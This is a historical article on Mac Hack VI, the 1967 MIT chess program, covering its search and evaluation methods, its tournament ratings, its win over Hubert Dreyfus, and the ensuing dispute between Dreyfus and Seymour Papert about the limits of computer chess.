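# Mac Hack VI: the 1967 MIT chess program and its game against Hubert Dreyfus

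## Computer chess before 1967 and what Dreyfus said about it

Richard Greenblatt, Donald Eastlake and Stephen Crocker wrote the chess program Mac Hack VI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the PDP-6 computer. In 1967 it became the first program to play in tournaments against people and the first to earn a chess rating. It also beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher who had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess.

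### How a program can play chess

Chess has exact rules and no hidden information, so in principle a machine could play it perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then working backwards from the results. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained why this is impossible in practice in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. A computer that checked a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

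A practical program looks ahead a short way and estimates the rest. Programmers measure the distance in plies, one ply being one move by one player. The moves and replies form a branching tree, and at the tips the program applies a static evaluation, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample formula counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It took off half a point for each of certain kinds of weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracted Black's total from White's, so a high score favours White.

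The program uses these scores to choose a move by minimax, which means it picks the move with the best outcome if both sides always play their best reply. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black always picks the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores Black can reach after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

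Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to White's first move and found that the move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. White already has a better move, so the other two replies cannot change the choice and the program skips them. If the −6 also turns up first under White's third move, the program can choose its move after scoring five of the nine positions. The saving depends on trying the strong replies early. In a tree four plies deep with 30 moves at every ply, the best possible ordering cuts the number of final positions to score from 810,000 to 1,799.

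Shannon's paper also described two kinds of search, and chess programmers disagreed for decades about which to use. Full-width search, his type A, considers every legal move at each ply down to a fixed depth. He estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a speed he thought very optimistic. A fixed depth can also end the search in the middle of an exchange. If the program scores a position just after White has taken a queen and just before Black takes one back, the score includes a White queen that is about to be captured. Shannon therefore preferred selective search, his type B, which follows only some of the legal moves but follows them until the position is quiet. The extra search of unsettled positions was later called quiescence search. The risk of selective search is that the program may discard a winning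 move because it looks bad at first, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture.

### The earlier programs

In the mid-1950s, a group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, had a program that played on a six-by-six board. It searched full-width to four plies and beat a beginner. Around 1957, Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM produced a selective program for the full board. History of Information describes it as the first complete chess program, and it could also beat an inexperienced player. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon followed in 1958 with a more elaborate selective program. Newell and Simon, who were among the founders of artificial intelligence research, hoped to learn from chess how people think.

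Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, described a period of "relative quiescence" after 1959. They considered a newer program from MIT probably the best to date, and reported that it had sometimes done well against quite good players who gave it odds such as a queen. Five MIT freshmen, including Alan Kotok, had started the program in 1959, building on John McCarthy's research, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Kotok described it in his 1962 bachelor's thesis, *A chess playing program for the IBM 7090 computer*, which McCarthy advised. McCarthy took the program with him to Stanford, where an improved version played a four-game match against a Soviet program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The Soviet program won 3–1 in 1967 after nine months of play, according to the museum's catalogue entry *John McCarthy,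 artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*.

Greenblatt, who had played chess against university students since childhood, came across printouts from that match in McCarthy's office. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalled being "horrified" by the play and thinking that he could do better. He objected above all to how sharply the Kotok program narrowed its search. As he remembered it, the program looked at the four best-looking moves at each of the first two plies, then three, three, two, two, one and one, for at most 576 lines of eight plies each. The program's initial ranking of moves is unreliable, and searching several candidates can correct it, but searching only one leaves nothing to compare.

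Greenblatt dated the visit to 1965, probably by mistake. A nine-month match that ended in 1967 could not have been under way in 1965, and *The Greenblatt Chess Program*, by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, dates the start of their work to mid-November 1966.

### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's report

Dreyfus came to the subject through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess the research led by Newell and Simon (Brey 2001). Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND issued the written version in December 1965.

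In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began with four forecasts that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Dreyfus suggested that researchers meet in November 1967 to compare these forecasts with the facts, and he used chess as his main example of how far the forecasts already were from the facts.

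Dreyfus writes, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He reports that the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had played five or six poor games, and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in the last official one, in October 1960. He gives no source for this game, and he presents it as a past result of one program. The later story that he thought no program could defeat a ten-year-old, repeated in the online article *MacHack Attack*, has no basis in the paper. He also says that a recent program by Burton Bloom at MIT "plays a stupid game". By his account, the only visible improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

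Dreyfus's December 1965 survey has a serious omission. It never mentions Kotok's program, although Kotok had written it at Dreyfus's own university and Newell and Simon had called it probably the best in existence sixteen months earlier. Dreyfus's use of the word "amateur" is also questionable. A few pages earlier, he quotes the judgement that Bernstein's program had played two "passable amateur games", and the Computer History Museum says that Kotok's program could beat amateurs by 1962. If an amateur is anyone who plays casually, Dreyfus's claim was doubtful on evidence he already had.

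If Dreyfus meant an ordinary club player on even terms, the record supports him. A program that needs to start a queen ahead is a weak player, and Greenblatt, who had no sympathy with Dreyfus, thought the Kotok program's analysis was poor. Newell and Simon also described a lull after 1959, which supports Dreyfus's complaint about slow progress. He was about right on the strength of the programs, but he left out the one that best tested his case.

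### Zeroing in and counting out

In the same paper, Dreyfus explains the programs' weakness using a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus calls the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", and argues that computers can only count out.

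Dreyfus thinks the player did not find the rook by counting out moves very fast and unconsciously. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, and the player still had most of the analysis to do after spotting the rook. Dreyfus also asks why a player whose unconscious counting was so quick and accurate would switch to slow conscious counting instead of letting the best move come to mind. In his account, cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness, which he calls fringe consciousness, and make some areas look promising or dangerous.

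A program without this ability needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to prune its tree. Dreyfus said that every known set of heuristics either threw out some possibly good moves or let the tree grow exponentially. He knew of one apparent exception, a program for finding checkmates. Newell and Simon reported that it found a combination eight moves deep after examining just 52 branches, mainly because it first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. Dreyfus answered that the program relied on continuous checks, which drastically reduced the number of relevant moves, and that nothing similar would work in the middle of a game.

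The psychology in this part of the paper has held up better than the inference about machines. Newell and Simon reported findings by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that fit it well. De Groot could not distinguish strong players from weak ones by how many positions they searched, but he could by testing their memory. After seeing a position for three to seven seconds, a grandmaster could set it up again perfectly, and weaker players did worse. The rook is a poor example, though, because the figure of a hundred refers to positions that a player reaches by imagining moves. Finding undefended pieces on the current board requires no imagined moves, and a program can do it in a static evaluation.

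Shannon had already written that a chess program should not copy how its designers played. Since computers were fast and accurate but bad at recognition, he wanted them to calculate more than people do, with some selection to limit the size of the search tree. Dreyfus did not rule this out. He wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and clever heuristics would go, but added that the recent slowdown suggested the limit might be near.

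### How far the theory commits Dreyfus on chess

In Part III of the paper, Dreyfus sorts intelligent activities into four areas and comes closest to a general claim about what computers cannot do.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, natural language | Wholly intractable |
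| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers | Suitable |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go | Suitable only to a small extent |

Dreyfus puts checkers and chess in different areas because a program can search deeply enough in checkers, but not in chess, without discarding moves on a hunch. He concedes that the line between the areas "need not be absolute" but says that in practice the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Seymour Papert, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, later dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of the contrast as "nothing but muddle" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

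Dreyfus put his view most strongly in the paper's summary, where he wrote that significant developments in Areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain is the only existing model. Read alone, that sounds like a flat denial that a digital computer could ever play good chess.

Dreyfus is more hesitant in the body of the text. He first says that because heuristics discard moves, there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot. He then weakens this claim considerably for chess, calling it "only a practical objection" for a finite game, since a machine could in principle calculate everything, or could sometimes examine random moves that it normally ignores. His argument here is mainly about betting on horses, where no one can list in advance all the facts that might matter.

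A few pages later, Dreyfus tries to show that chess programs are limited in principle as well as in practice. To score a position, he argues, a program must determine whether a piece is in danger. That depends on attackers and defenders, but also on whether a capture would uncover a check or allow a forced mate, on the stage of the game and on who has the initiative. To define those things exactly, the programmer will eventually need the notion of danger again. The program must therefore either stop the analysis somewhere and play crudely, or continue it forever and never move. People avoid this problem by making the idea of danger only as precise as the decision requires.

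The weak point in this argument is the word "crudely". Shannon had proposed to keep the scoring rough and let search deal with captures, checks and threats by playing them out until the position was quiet. Such a program doesn't need a complete definition of danger, because it tries the moves and finds out whether a piece will be lost. How well a program can play by combining rough scoring with search is then a question for experiment. Dreyfus partly concedes this when he says it is unclear how complete the definitions would have to be for good or even mediocre chess.

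Dreyfus therefore makes a forecast in Part III, supported by an argument that falls short of proof. He expected heuristic programs on digital computers to make little further progress in chess and thought they were near their limit. He did not say that such a machine could never beat an amateur, and he gave neither a date nor a standard of play that would refute him. He recommended a partnership, saying that a player who did the zeroing in and left the counting out to a machine "would be a formidable opponent".

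## How Mac Hack VI chose its moves and how it fared in tournaments, 1966 to 1969

Eleven months after RAND issued Dreyfus's report, Greenblatt started work on the kind of program that Dreyfus doubted, one that searched selectively, guided by rules of thumb. *MacHack Attack* describes the program as Kotok's with fifty heuristics added, but Greenblatt told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that he wrote it from scratch and never looked at Kotok's code. He had it playing chess within a few weeks.

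The name Mac Hack VI combines Project MAC, the MIT research project that paid for part of the work, with the PDP-6 computer. Greenblatt put the machine's speed at about ten microseconds per instruction, or 100,000 instructions a second, while *MacHack Attack* gives 225,000. The machine came with a memory of 16K 36-bit words. The laboratory later bought a 256K memory for just under $400,000, which Greenblatt thought was one of the largest in the world at the time. According to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a blog article that draws on interviews with Greenblatt in 2020, the program ran in the 16K memory for its first two tournaments and took up nearly all of it.

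### From the opening book to a list of moves

At the start of a game the program looked for the position in its opening book, a store of standard moves. Larry Kaufman, an MIT student and national chess master, compiled the book, which Greenblatt thought held 8,000 to 10,000 moves. The program was better at tactics than at strategy, so Kaufman favoured offbeat, unbalanced openings rather than simply picking the best moves by human standards. These openings led to open positions, where captures and threats matter more than slow manoeuvring. Most games left the book after six or seven moves, and an opponent could end its use at once by starting with an odd pawn move.

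Outside the book, the plausible move generator scored and ranked every legal move so that the search could concentrate on the most promising. It relied on tables of which squares each side controlled, which pieces were pinned in front of more valuable ones, and which attacks lay hidden behind another piece. It also estimated who would gain if both sides kept capturing on a given square. After each move the program adjusted the tables instead of rebuilding them, subtracting one for each square a piece no longer attacked and adding one for each square it newly attacked. The Computer History Museum counts fifty heuristics in the program, drawn from Greenblatt's own knowledge of chess.

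### The search

The program then tried the top-ranked moves, the top-ranked replies to each, and so on for five plies, with alpha-beta pruning. In 2005 Greenblatt read out the widths from a listing from the program's third tournament: 15 moves at the first ply, 15 at the second, then 9, 9 and 7. Captures were in addition to these. If the search went deeper than five plies, the width stayed at seven, because Greenblatt did not trust the ranking enough to go lower.

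In *Mac Hack VI competes* (2010), Lawrence Krakauer, who was at the laboratory, remembers the program considering only "the top six or so" moves. The listing is better evidence than a memory more than forty years old, but they could both be right, since Krakauer also says the programmers sometimes changed the search settings when the program was short of time.

At the end of the five plies, the program checked whether the position was suitable for scoring. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* describes an extra layer of search when the program's own pieces were open to capture. Greenblatt explained that a player with two pieces under attack has only one move and may lose the piece that stays put. A score taken at that moment could be badly wrong. Quiescence search then followed the captures and recaptures until they ran out.

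Greenblatt also had to make the scores comparable. A position usually looks better for the side that has just moved, so scores for lines ending on odd and even plies are biased in opposite directions. He estimated the size of this bias and corrected for it. When a line consisted of forced moves, the program sometimes played it out to the end and started another short search from there, which let it search much deeper in one small part of the tree.

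The static evaluation is the least certain part of the design. In *Forty five years ago*, an online discussion among chess programmers, a contributor called sje wrote that, as he understood it, the heuristics for choosing moves also helped score positions, so a position's score depended partly on the moves that led there. The contributors had only machine-code copies of the program, possibly modified, and no original source code.

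If sje is right, the scoring fitted awkwardly with the program's best-known innovation, the transposition table. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and *MacHack Attack* says this happens with about a quarter of all move sequences. Mac Hack VI kept a table of positions it had already examined, so it could look up the earlier result instead of repeating the work. The Chessprogramming wiki calls it the first chess program to do so. But in sje's account, a position's score depended partly on the moves that led to it, and a table with one score for each position doesn't take those moves into account.

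According to the wiki, which cites a 1970 paper by Albert Zobrist, the table also had 32K entries. That many could not have fitted into a 16K memory, so the program must have played its first two tournaments with a much smaller table or none.

### How much the program had to search

With 30 legal moves at every ply, a five-ply search has 30^5, or 24.3 million, final positions. Greenblatt's widths of 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7 moves at successive plies reduce this to 127,575.

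Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of lines again. With perfect move ordering, the program needs to search only two sets of lines. To show that it can do no better, it tries all its own moves against one good reply each, which gives 15 × 9 × 7 = 945 lines. To show that it can do no worse, it tries all the opponent's replies to its own best moves, which gives 15 × 9 = 135. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 1,079.

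*MacHack Attack* puts the program's speed at about ten positions a second. At that rate the four possible searches would take very different times.

| Five-ply search | Final positions | Time at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 moves at each ply, no pruning | 24,300,000 | 28 days |
| 30 moves at each ply, perfect alpha-beta | 27,899 | 46 minutes |
| Greenblatt's widths, no pruning | 127,575 | 3.5 hours |
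| Greenblatt's widths, perfect alpha-beta | 1,079 | 1.8 minutes |

Greenblatt remembered a tournament limit of 40 or 45 moves in two hours for each side, or about three minutes a move. Only the last search in the table fits within that limit. Selection or pruning alone would have been far too slow on this machine. The plausible move generator helped with both, because it chose which moves to search and put the likely best ones first.

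The program actually searched more than 1,079 positions, because its move ordering was never perfect and the extra captures and quiescence search added more positions. Greenblatt recalled that each additional ply made the program about six times slower. He explained this factor as the square root of the roughly 36 legal moves in an average position, but that rule applies to a full-width search with perfect ordering. For the program's narrower search, the best case is a factor of about four.

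Even 1,079 positions is more than ten times the hundred or so that Newell, Shaw and Simon attributed to a human player. Mac Hack VI narrowed its options only from about 30 moves to 15, then used what Dreyfus called counting out to choose among them.

### A king in the open and a queen sacrifice

Krakauer describes two tournament games that show what the program could miss and find with this design, though he warns that he may not remember them accurately.

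In the first game, a Class D player known for strange moves offered the program a piece that only its king could capture. The program took it. He offered another piece and then a pawn, and the program took those too, which left its king on the fourth rank, in the middle of the board. The laboratory's chess experts later decided that the program had played correctly up to that point. It could have brought the king back by giving up a pawn or two and still had a good chance of winning.

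But nothing in the program penalized an exposed king. The program was two pieces and a pawn ahead, so it scored the position highly and went on developing its other pieces until the opponent checkmated it. The score collapsed only when the mate came within range of the search. Greenblatt then began to add king safety to the code. The game illustrates the danger of combining rough scoring with search, which can correct the score only if the consequences appear within a few plies.

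The second game was played later, when the program was stronger. A master following the game at the laboratory noticed that the program could force mate by first sacrificing its queen. The others ran to the printer, which had already listed the legal moves in order of plausibility. The queen sacrifice was last, so a search limited to the top 15 moves would have excluded it.

The program played the queen sacrifice anyway, and its score showed a certain win. Greenblatt was puzzled until he realised that the sacrifice was also a check, and that he had told the program to search every check, however bad it looked. After finding a possible mate, the program had examined every legal reply at each level to make sure the opponent had no escape. Meanwhile, the team's representative at the tournament telephoned in distress because the computer was throwing away its queen.

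The ranking had made the mistake that Shannon feared from selective search, and the program examined the winning move only because of an exception for checks. It would not have examined a winning move that looked equally bad but gave no check and captured nothing.

### The first tournament

On Saturday 21 January 1967, members of the laboratory put a teletype, a heavy keyboard and printer, into the boot of a taxi and drove it to the Young Men's Christian Union in Boston. The PDP-6 stayed in Cambridge. Stewart Nelson, a student who knew telephone systems well, connected the teletype to the computer through the building's telephone line. Bill Gosper and Allen Moulton operated the computer, and Alan Baisley, another strong player at MIT, typed in the opponents' moves and played the program's replies on the board. A device clamped over the chess clock sent a tone down the line so the program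 could track its time.

The program entered the event, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, as "Robert Q". The magazine *Chess Life* described this as the first known time that a computer had played people under regular tournament conditions. Earlier programs had mostly played their own programmers and colleagues, according to the magazine's announcement, which is reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *February 1967 'On the Cover'* (2017). None of the later accounts mentions an earlier case.

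In the first round the program met Carl Wagner, an MIT student rated 2163. It was a pawn down by move 10, gave up its queen for a pawn on move 52 and lost on move 55. A newspaper in Maine ran the headline "MIT Computer Loses to Human in Chess". The program lost three of its other four games and drew one, against a player named Conroy.

Benjamin Landey, the tournament director, wrote in *Chess Life* that the program in its current state was "a beginner", in a report reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017). It had found a couple of pretty combinations but was very weak in the endgame, when few pieces remain. *MacHack Attack* attributes this weakness to a centre-control heuristic, which held back pawns that should have advanced to promotion. Greenblatt admitted that he had done only the bare minimum on endgames because he thought they came up too rarely at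 this level to justify more work.

### The first wins

Landey, who had described the program as a beginner, became the first person to lose a tournament game to it when it mated him on move 21. *Chess and Computers* reproduces the game from a 1968 column by Bobby Fischer, the United States champion, who called Landey's play "a disgrace to the human race". *MacHack Attack* gives Landey's rating as 1510, while Greenblatt remembered it as about 1440. Greenblatt placed the win in the second tournament, about a month after the first, but *MacHack Attack* places it in the Boston Amateur championship that spring.

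The third tournament was the first in which the program won more games than it lost. Greenblatt read three wins and a draw from his listing, whereas *MacHack Attack* gives two wins and two draws for the Boston Amateur championship, apparently the same event. The second version fits better with *MacHack Attack*'s total for 1967 of 3 wins, 12 losses and 3 draws in four tournaments, because Greenblatt's would make four wins by the third tournament. The program had played the first two tournaments with the small memory, but Greenblatt was also rewriting it during this time, so nobody can say how much the larger memory contributed to the improvement.

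The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer writes in a ChessBase article that the program also won a prize for Class D players at a local tournament. A 1967 film discussed in the forum thread *Early computer chess video* shows the trophy. Schaeffer quotes Greenblatt's 1992 summary, in which the best results were a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw against one rated 1880.

### What the ratings mean

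The program's published ratings range from 1239 to 1820, mainly because they come from different dates and are of different kinds. An official rating changes gradually as results come in, and the United States Chess Federation marked it as provisional while a player had few games. A performance rating uses the results of only one tournament, so it can vary widely over four or five games.

| Figure | Kind of rating | Source |
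|---|---|---|
| 1239 | Official, provisional, after January 1967 | Chess for All Ages |
| 1338 | Official, provisional, June 1967 | Chess for All Ages |
| 1493 | Official, provisional, later in 1967 | Chess for All Ages |
| 1529 | Official, end of 1968 | *MacHack Attack* |
| 1820 | Performance in its best tournament | ChessBase |

Greenblatt believed the official rating was 1523, which is close to the last official figure. The often repeated figure of 1400 appears in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005), which describes it as the level of a good high-school player. It matches no entry in the rating lists, but it lies between the two later figures for 1967 and is probably a round number for that year.

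The official figures better reflect how well the program usually played. They put it in Class D for the first half of 1967 and in Class C, the class of an average tournament player, by the end of the year. The 1820 would be Class A, but it comes from one good weekend. Most people who play chess never enter a tournament, so the program ranked higher among all players than among rated ones. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, it was better than all earlier programs and most casual players.

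Mac Hack VI became the first program with a rating partly because the Massachusetts association and the national federation made it an honorary member so that it could enter tournaments under their rules. The national certificate was valid "Until superseded by Mac Hack VII", because the federation mistook the computer's model number for the program's version number.

### The people behind the program

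The rating covered several versions of the program, because Greenblatt changed the code after every tournament. Krakauer thinks that the version in the last round sometimes differed from the version in the first. At first the programmers also decided during play when to offer or accept a draw, and they could reduce the depth or width of the search if time was running out. The federation eventually objected, and Greenblatt wrote code to make these decisions.

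Krakauer gives an example from the first tournament. After four losses, he says, the program reached a decent endgame in the fifth round, and the programmers offered a draw to an elderly opponent, who accepted and might have won if he had played on. Greenblatt also remembered the opponent as an older local celebrity, and in 2005 identified him as Landey. But in the *Chess Life* report, the tournament's only draw was the game with Conroy, which ended on move 34 with White repeating checks. Landey wrote the report and is unlikely to have left out his own game. The offer may have come at a later event, since the program drew two more games that year.

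None of the accounts describes anyone choosing moves for the program. The help with draws could have gained it an occasional half point, which matters a little in a record of 18 games but does not explain the wins.

Mac Hack VI's tournament career was short. Greenblatt had other work, and each tournament took up the laboratory's computer and several people for a weekend. He remembered about half a dozen events, although *MacHack Attack* counts 18 by 1969. Harold Dondis reported on a rematch with Landey in the *Boston Globe* of 19 January 1969, in a column reproduced in Fischer Newspaper Archives' *The Gift of Chess* (2021). A BBC team making a programme about artificial intelligence had asked to film a game against the program and would accept only Landey as the opponent. The program exposed its king's side, Landey missed some chances and then won a rook for a lesser piece, and Greenblatt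 resigned for the program. Dondis added that some people now thought the program needed something other than a numerical method for evaluating moves, in which case a computer world champion "may be long deferred".

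## The game against Dreyfus and the dispute that followed, 1967 to 1972

Mac Hack VI played its best-known game against Hubert Dreyfus at MIT, outside any tournament. Seymour Papert wrote soon afterwards that he had arranged the game. His account appears in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, a long memo from January 1968 that The Daily Papert reproduces.

Greenblatt gave the Computer History Museum a different account in 2005, saying that Gerald Sussman, a member of his group, brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game. Both accounts may be true, since Sussman could have delivered Papert's invitation. If they conflict, Papert is the better witness because he was describing something he had done himself not long before. Greenblatt was speaking almost forty years after the game, and in a 1992 interview, which a reader quotes on the Chessgames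 page *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, he said he was not present when the program played Dreyfus.

The date of the game is uncertain. Greenblatt placed it before the program's first tournament, which began on 21 January 1967. Papert wrote that it was played while Dreyfus's essay "Phenomenology and Artificial Intelligence" was in press. The essay appeared in a book in 1967, so it could already have been in press that January. A game file from Wolfram gives the date as 22 September 1967, without a source. A September game would have left little more than three months for a newsletter to print it, for Dreyfus to reply and for Papert to write about both. An early date seems more likely, but Greenblatt's memory for dates was poor. The usual date of 1967, with no month, is as exact as the evidence allows, and even December 1966 is possible.

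Knowing the month of the game would help to show how good the program was when Dreyfus lost to it. After the January tournament, *Chess Life* called the program's play "extremely erratic" in a report reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017). By September the program had won tournament games and had a much larger memory.

### How the game went

Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves. The Chessgames page classifies the opening as a Giuoco Piano, one of the oldest in chess. Each side advances the pawn in front of its king, brings out a knight, and aims a bishop at the weak square beside the enemy king.

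*MacHack Attack* describes the turning points. The program was winning when Dreyfus found a move that threatened its queen, the most powerful piece on the board. The program gave check with that queen. A player must answer a check immediately, so Dreyfus had no time to take the queen. The program kept checking until it could attack his king and queen together, a tactic called a fork. He had to save the king, and the program exchanged queens. His position then got worse, and the program checkmated him in the middle of the board, far from where a king normally shelters.

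If *MacHack Attack* is accurate, the program saved its queen from Dreyfus with a run of checks in the middle of the game. This suited the program's design, because checks leave so few replies that the search can follow them a long way. In 1965 Dreyfus had doubted that a method built on continuous checks would work at that stage of a game.

### Trounced, or a cliffhanger?

Papert wrote in the memo that he saw Dreyfus "very roundly trounced" and that the machine won "effortlessly". *MacHack Attack* quotes Herbert Simon, who called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (weak players) and described fiendish plans and moments of disaster.

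Simon's words are poorly sourced. *MacHack Attack* gives no source for them, or for its statement that Simon watched the game. The Chessprogramming wiki repeats both but cites only *MacHack Attack*, so it isn't independent support. Simon worked at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh, and Papert does not mention him as a spectator. He could have judged the game just as well by playing through the printed moves. He also had other ways to hear about the program. The wiki lists a letter that Stephen Coles sent to him and Allen Newell on 23 April 1967, after Coles had lost to the program.

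Whoever first called the game a cliffhanger, that description fits better than "effortlessly", because the program reportedly had to rescue its queen with a string of checks. "Roundly trounced" is fair if it refers to the finish. Papert was writing a polemic and had good reason to leave out that Dreyfus nearly won the program's queen.

Later commentators agree that neither side played well. Wolfram, which uses the game to demonstrate its chess software, calls Dreyfus an amateur and the program "not at all strong either". A chess coach who reviewed the moves after Dreyfus's death was harsher, calling him "simply a beginner" in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*. Greenblatt also thought that Dreyfus was a weak player who overrated himself.

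The result alone is weak evidence of how strong either side was. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 per cent, and a player rated 400 points above scores about 91 per cent. If the program played at 1239, its rating after the January tournament, and draws are ignored, someone rated 1439 would lose to it about one game in four, and someone rated 1639 about one in eleven. Nobody had said that Dreyfus was a strong club player, and the program's win makes it unlikely that he was.

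One loss would have been enough to refute Dreyfus if he had meant that no program could ever beat an amateur, and if he was an amateur himself. But if the coach is right that he was a beginner, the game added nothing, because the Los Alamos program had already beaten a beginner in the 1950s. Mac Hack's draw with Conroy, who was rated 1412, and its win over Landey are better evidence against Dreyfus because both opponents were rated tournament players.

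### A fact or a prediction?

The game reached other researchers through the newsletter of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to Papert, the newsletter printed the moves with only the phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess", from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, as comment, though he does not say which issue. Dreyfus replied indignantly that this misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

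Dreyfus had a point, because the sentence in his paper begins with "Still", which Papert leaves out when he quotes it. "Still no chess program can" most naturally describes how things stood in 1965, but without "Still" the sentence reads more easily as a general law. Papert partly admits this in a footnote, saying that "no program can" may mean either that no such program exists or that none could possibly exist. He adds that it is unclear "who misread whom".

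A review by the computer scientist David Kuck also gave Dreyfus some support, though it was not about him. Kuck (1968) reviewed the paper by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* and called their program the first "to play a creditable amateur tournament game". He wrote that earlier programs had played a scaled-down game, parts of the game or a weak game overall. If Kuck was right, no program in 1965 played at the level of an amateur in tournaments, and Dreyfus's sentence was true in that sense.

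Papert was not satisfied. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. The question is fair, because Dreyfus used the sentence to argue that the field had stalled, and readers who liked the paper took it as a forecast. A magazine item from shortly before Simon's ten years ran out, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, called the paper "lovely" and summed up its answer to Simon's forecasts as "can't, and won't". The "won't" is a prediction, which is a reasonable reading of the whole paper, though not of the one sentence.

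### Papert's dilemma

Papert therefore turned from the sentence to the theory behind it. Dreyfus had said in the 1965 paper that significant developments in chess would have to wait for a different kind of computer, so Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development.

Papert argues that if Dreyfus says no because the program plays only decent tournament chess and has not won the world championship, he has no right to accuse researchers of coming close to "self-delusion". Most of them, Papert says, hope only to give machines ordinary human competence, and failing to build a better translator than Baudelaire would not make them deluded.

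If Dreyfus instead says yes, admitting that he was wrong about chess but keeping his general theory, Papert asks why anyone should trust the theory elsewhere. Dreyfus had concluded from the difficulties of existing programs that "the boundary is near". If that method misplaced the boundary for chess, it may also have misplaced it for translation or pattern recognition.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker. Simon had forecast a world champion by 1967, and a program that lost most of its games to club players fell short of that forecast. Dreyfus could dismiss Mac Hack VI as insignificant and still say that Simon had been far too optimistic. But as Papert saw, Dreyfus would then have to specify a "near" boundary somewhere beyond the play of most people who know the rules.

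Dreyfus's evidence that chess programs were near their limit was a handful of poor games and a few years without visible progress. Papert attributed both to programming errors. He thought the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of errors, and that Greenblatt's may have been the first with few enough to show its real ability. He gives no list of errors, so this is partly a guess. Greenblatt instead blamed the Kotok program's design, saying it searched too few moves. Programmers can fix either fault on an ordinary digital computer.

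Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. He pointed out that Greenblatt's program could combine full-width and selective search. It could examine every legal move for the first few plies, which protected it from the simple traps that catch novices, and become selective only further down. It could still miss a good move deeper in the tree, as people can. Papert compared the plausible move generator to what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", though he warned against taking the comparison too literally.

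### The trouble with checkers

Dreyfus's theory also had to explain why programs did well at checkers and badly at chess. He had written that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Huston Smith, another MIT professor, repeated the figure in a manuscript, and Papert used the figure to show that neither man had done the arithmetic.

Papert assumed five legal moves per position, a deliberately low figure for checkers. Looking twenty moves ahead would then require examining 5^20 sequences, or about 95 trillion. At a million sequences a second, choosing a single move would take about three years. With seven legal moves per position, which Papert considered the true average, it would take about 2,500 years.

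Papert's calculation ignores alpha-beta pruning, so it is less decisive than it looks. With seven moves per position and perfect move ordering, pruning would reduce the search to about 565 million final positions. *MacHack Attack* says that Kotok's program examined 1,100 chess positions a second on an IBM 7090. At that speed, a twenty-ply search would still take six days a move, so Papert's conclusion holds. No checkers program of the 1960s could search every possibility to that depth.

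This damages the theory more than the lost game does. Dreyfus put checkers among the activities that suit digital computers and chess among those that mostly do not, because he thought checkers programs did not need to discard moves on a hunch. In fact both games were far too large to search completely, so programs for both had to stop early and estimate. Chess has a larger tree, with about 30 legal moves per position compared with seven in checkers. Without pruning, a chess search grows as large as the twenty-ply checkers search between its eleventh and twelfth ply. That difference is large, but a faster computer or a better program can make it matter less, and it is no reason to think that chess needs a different kind of machine.

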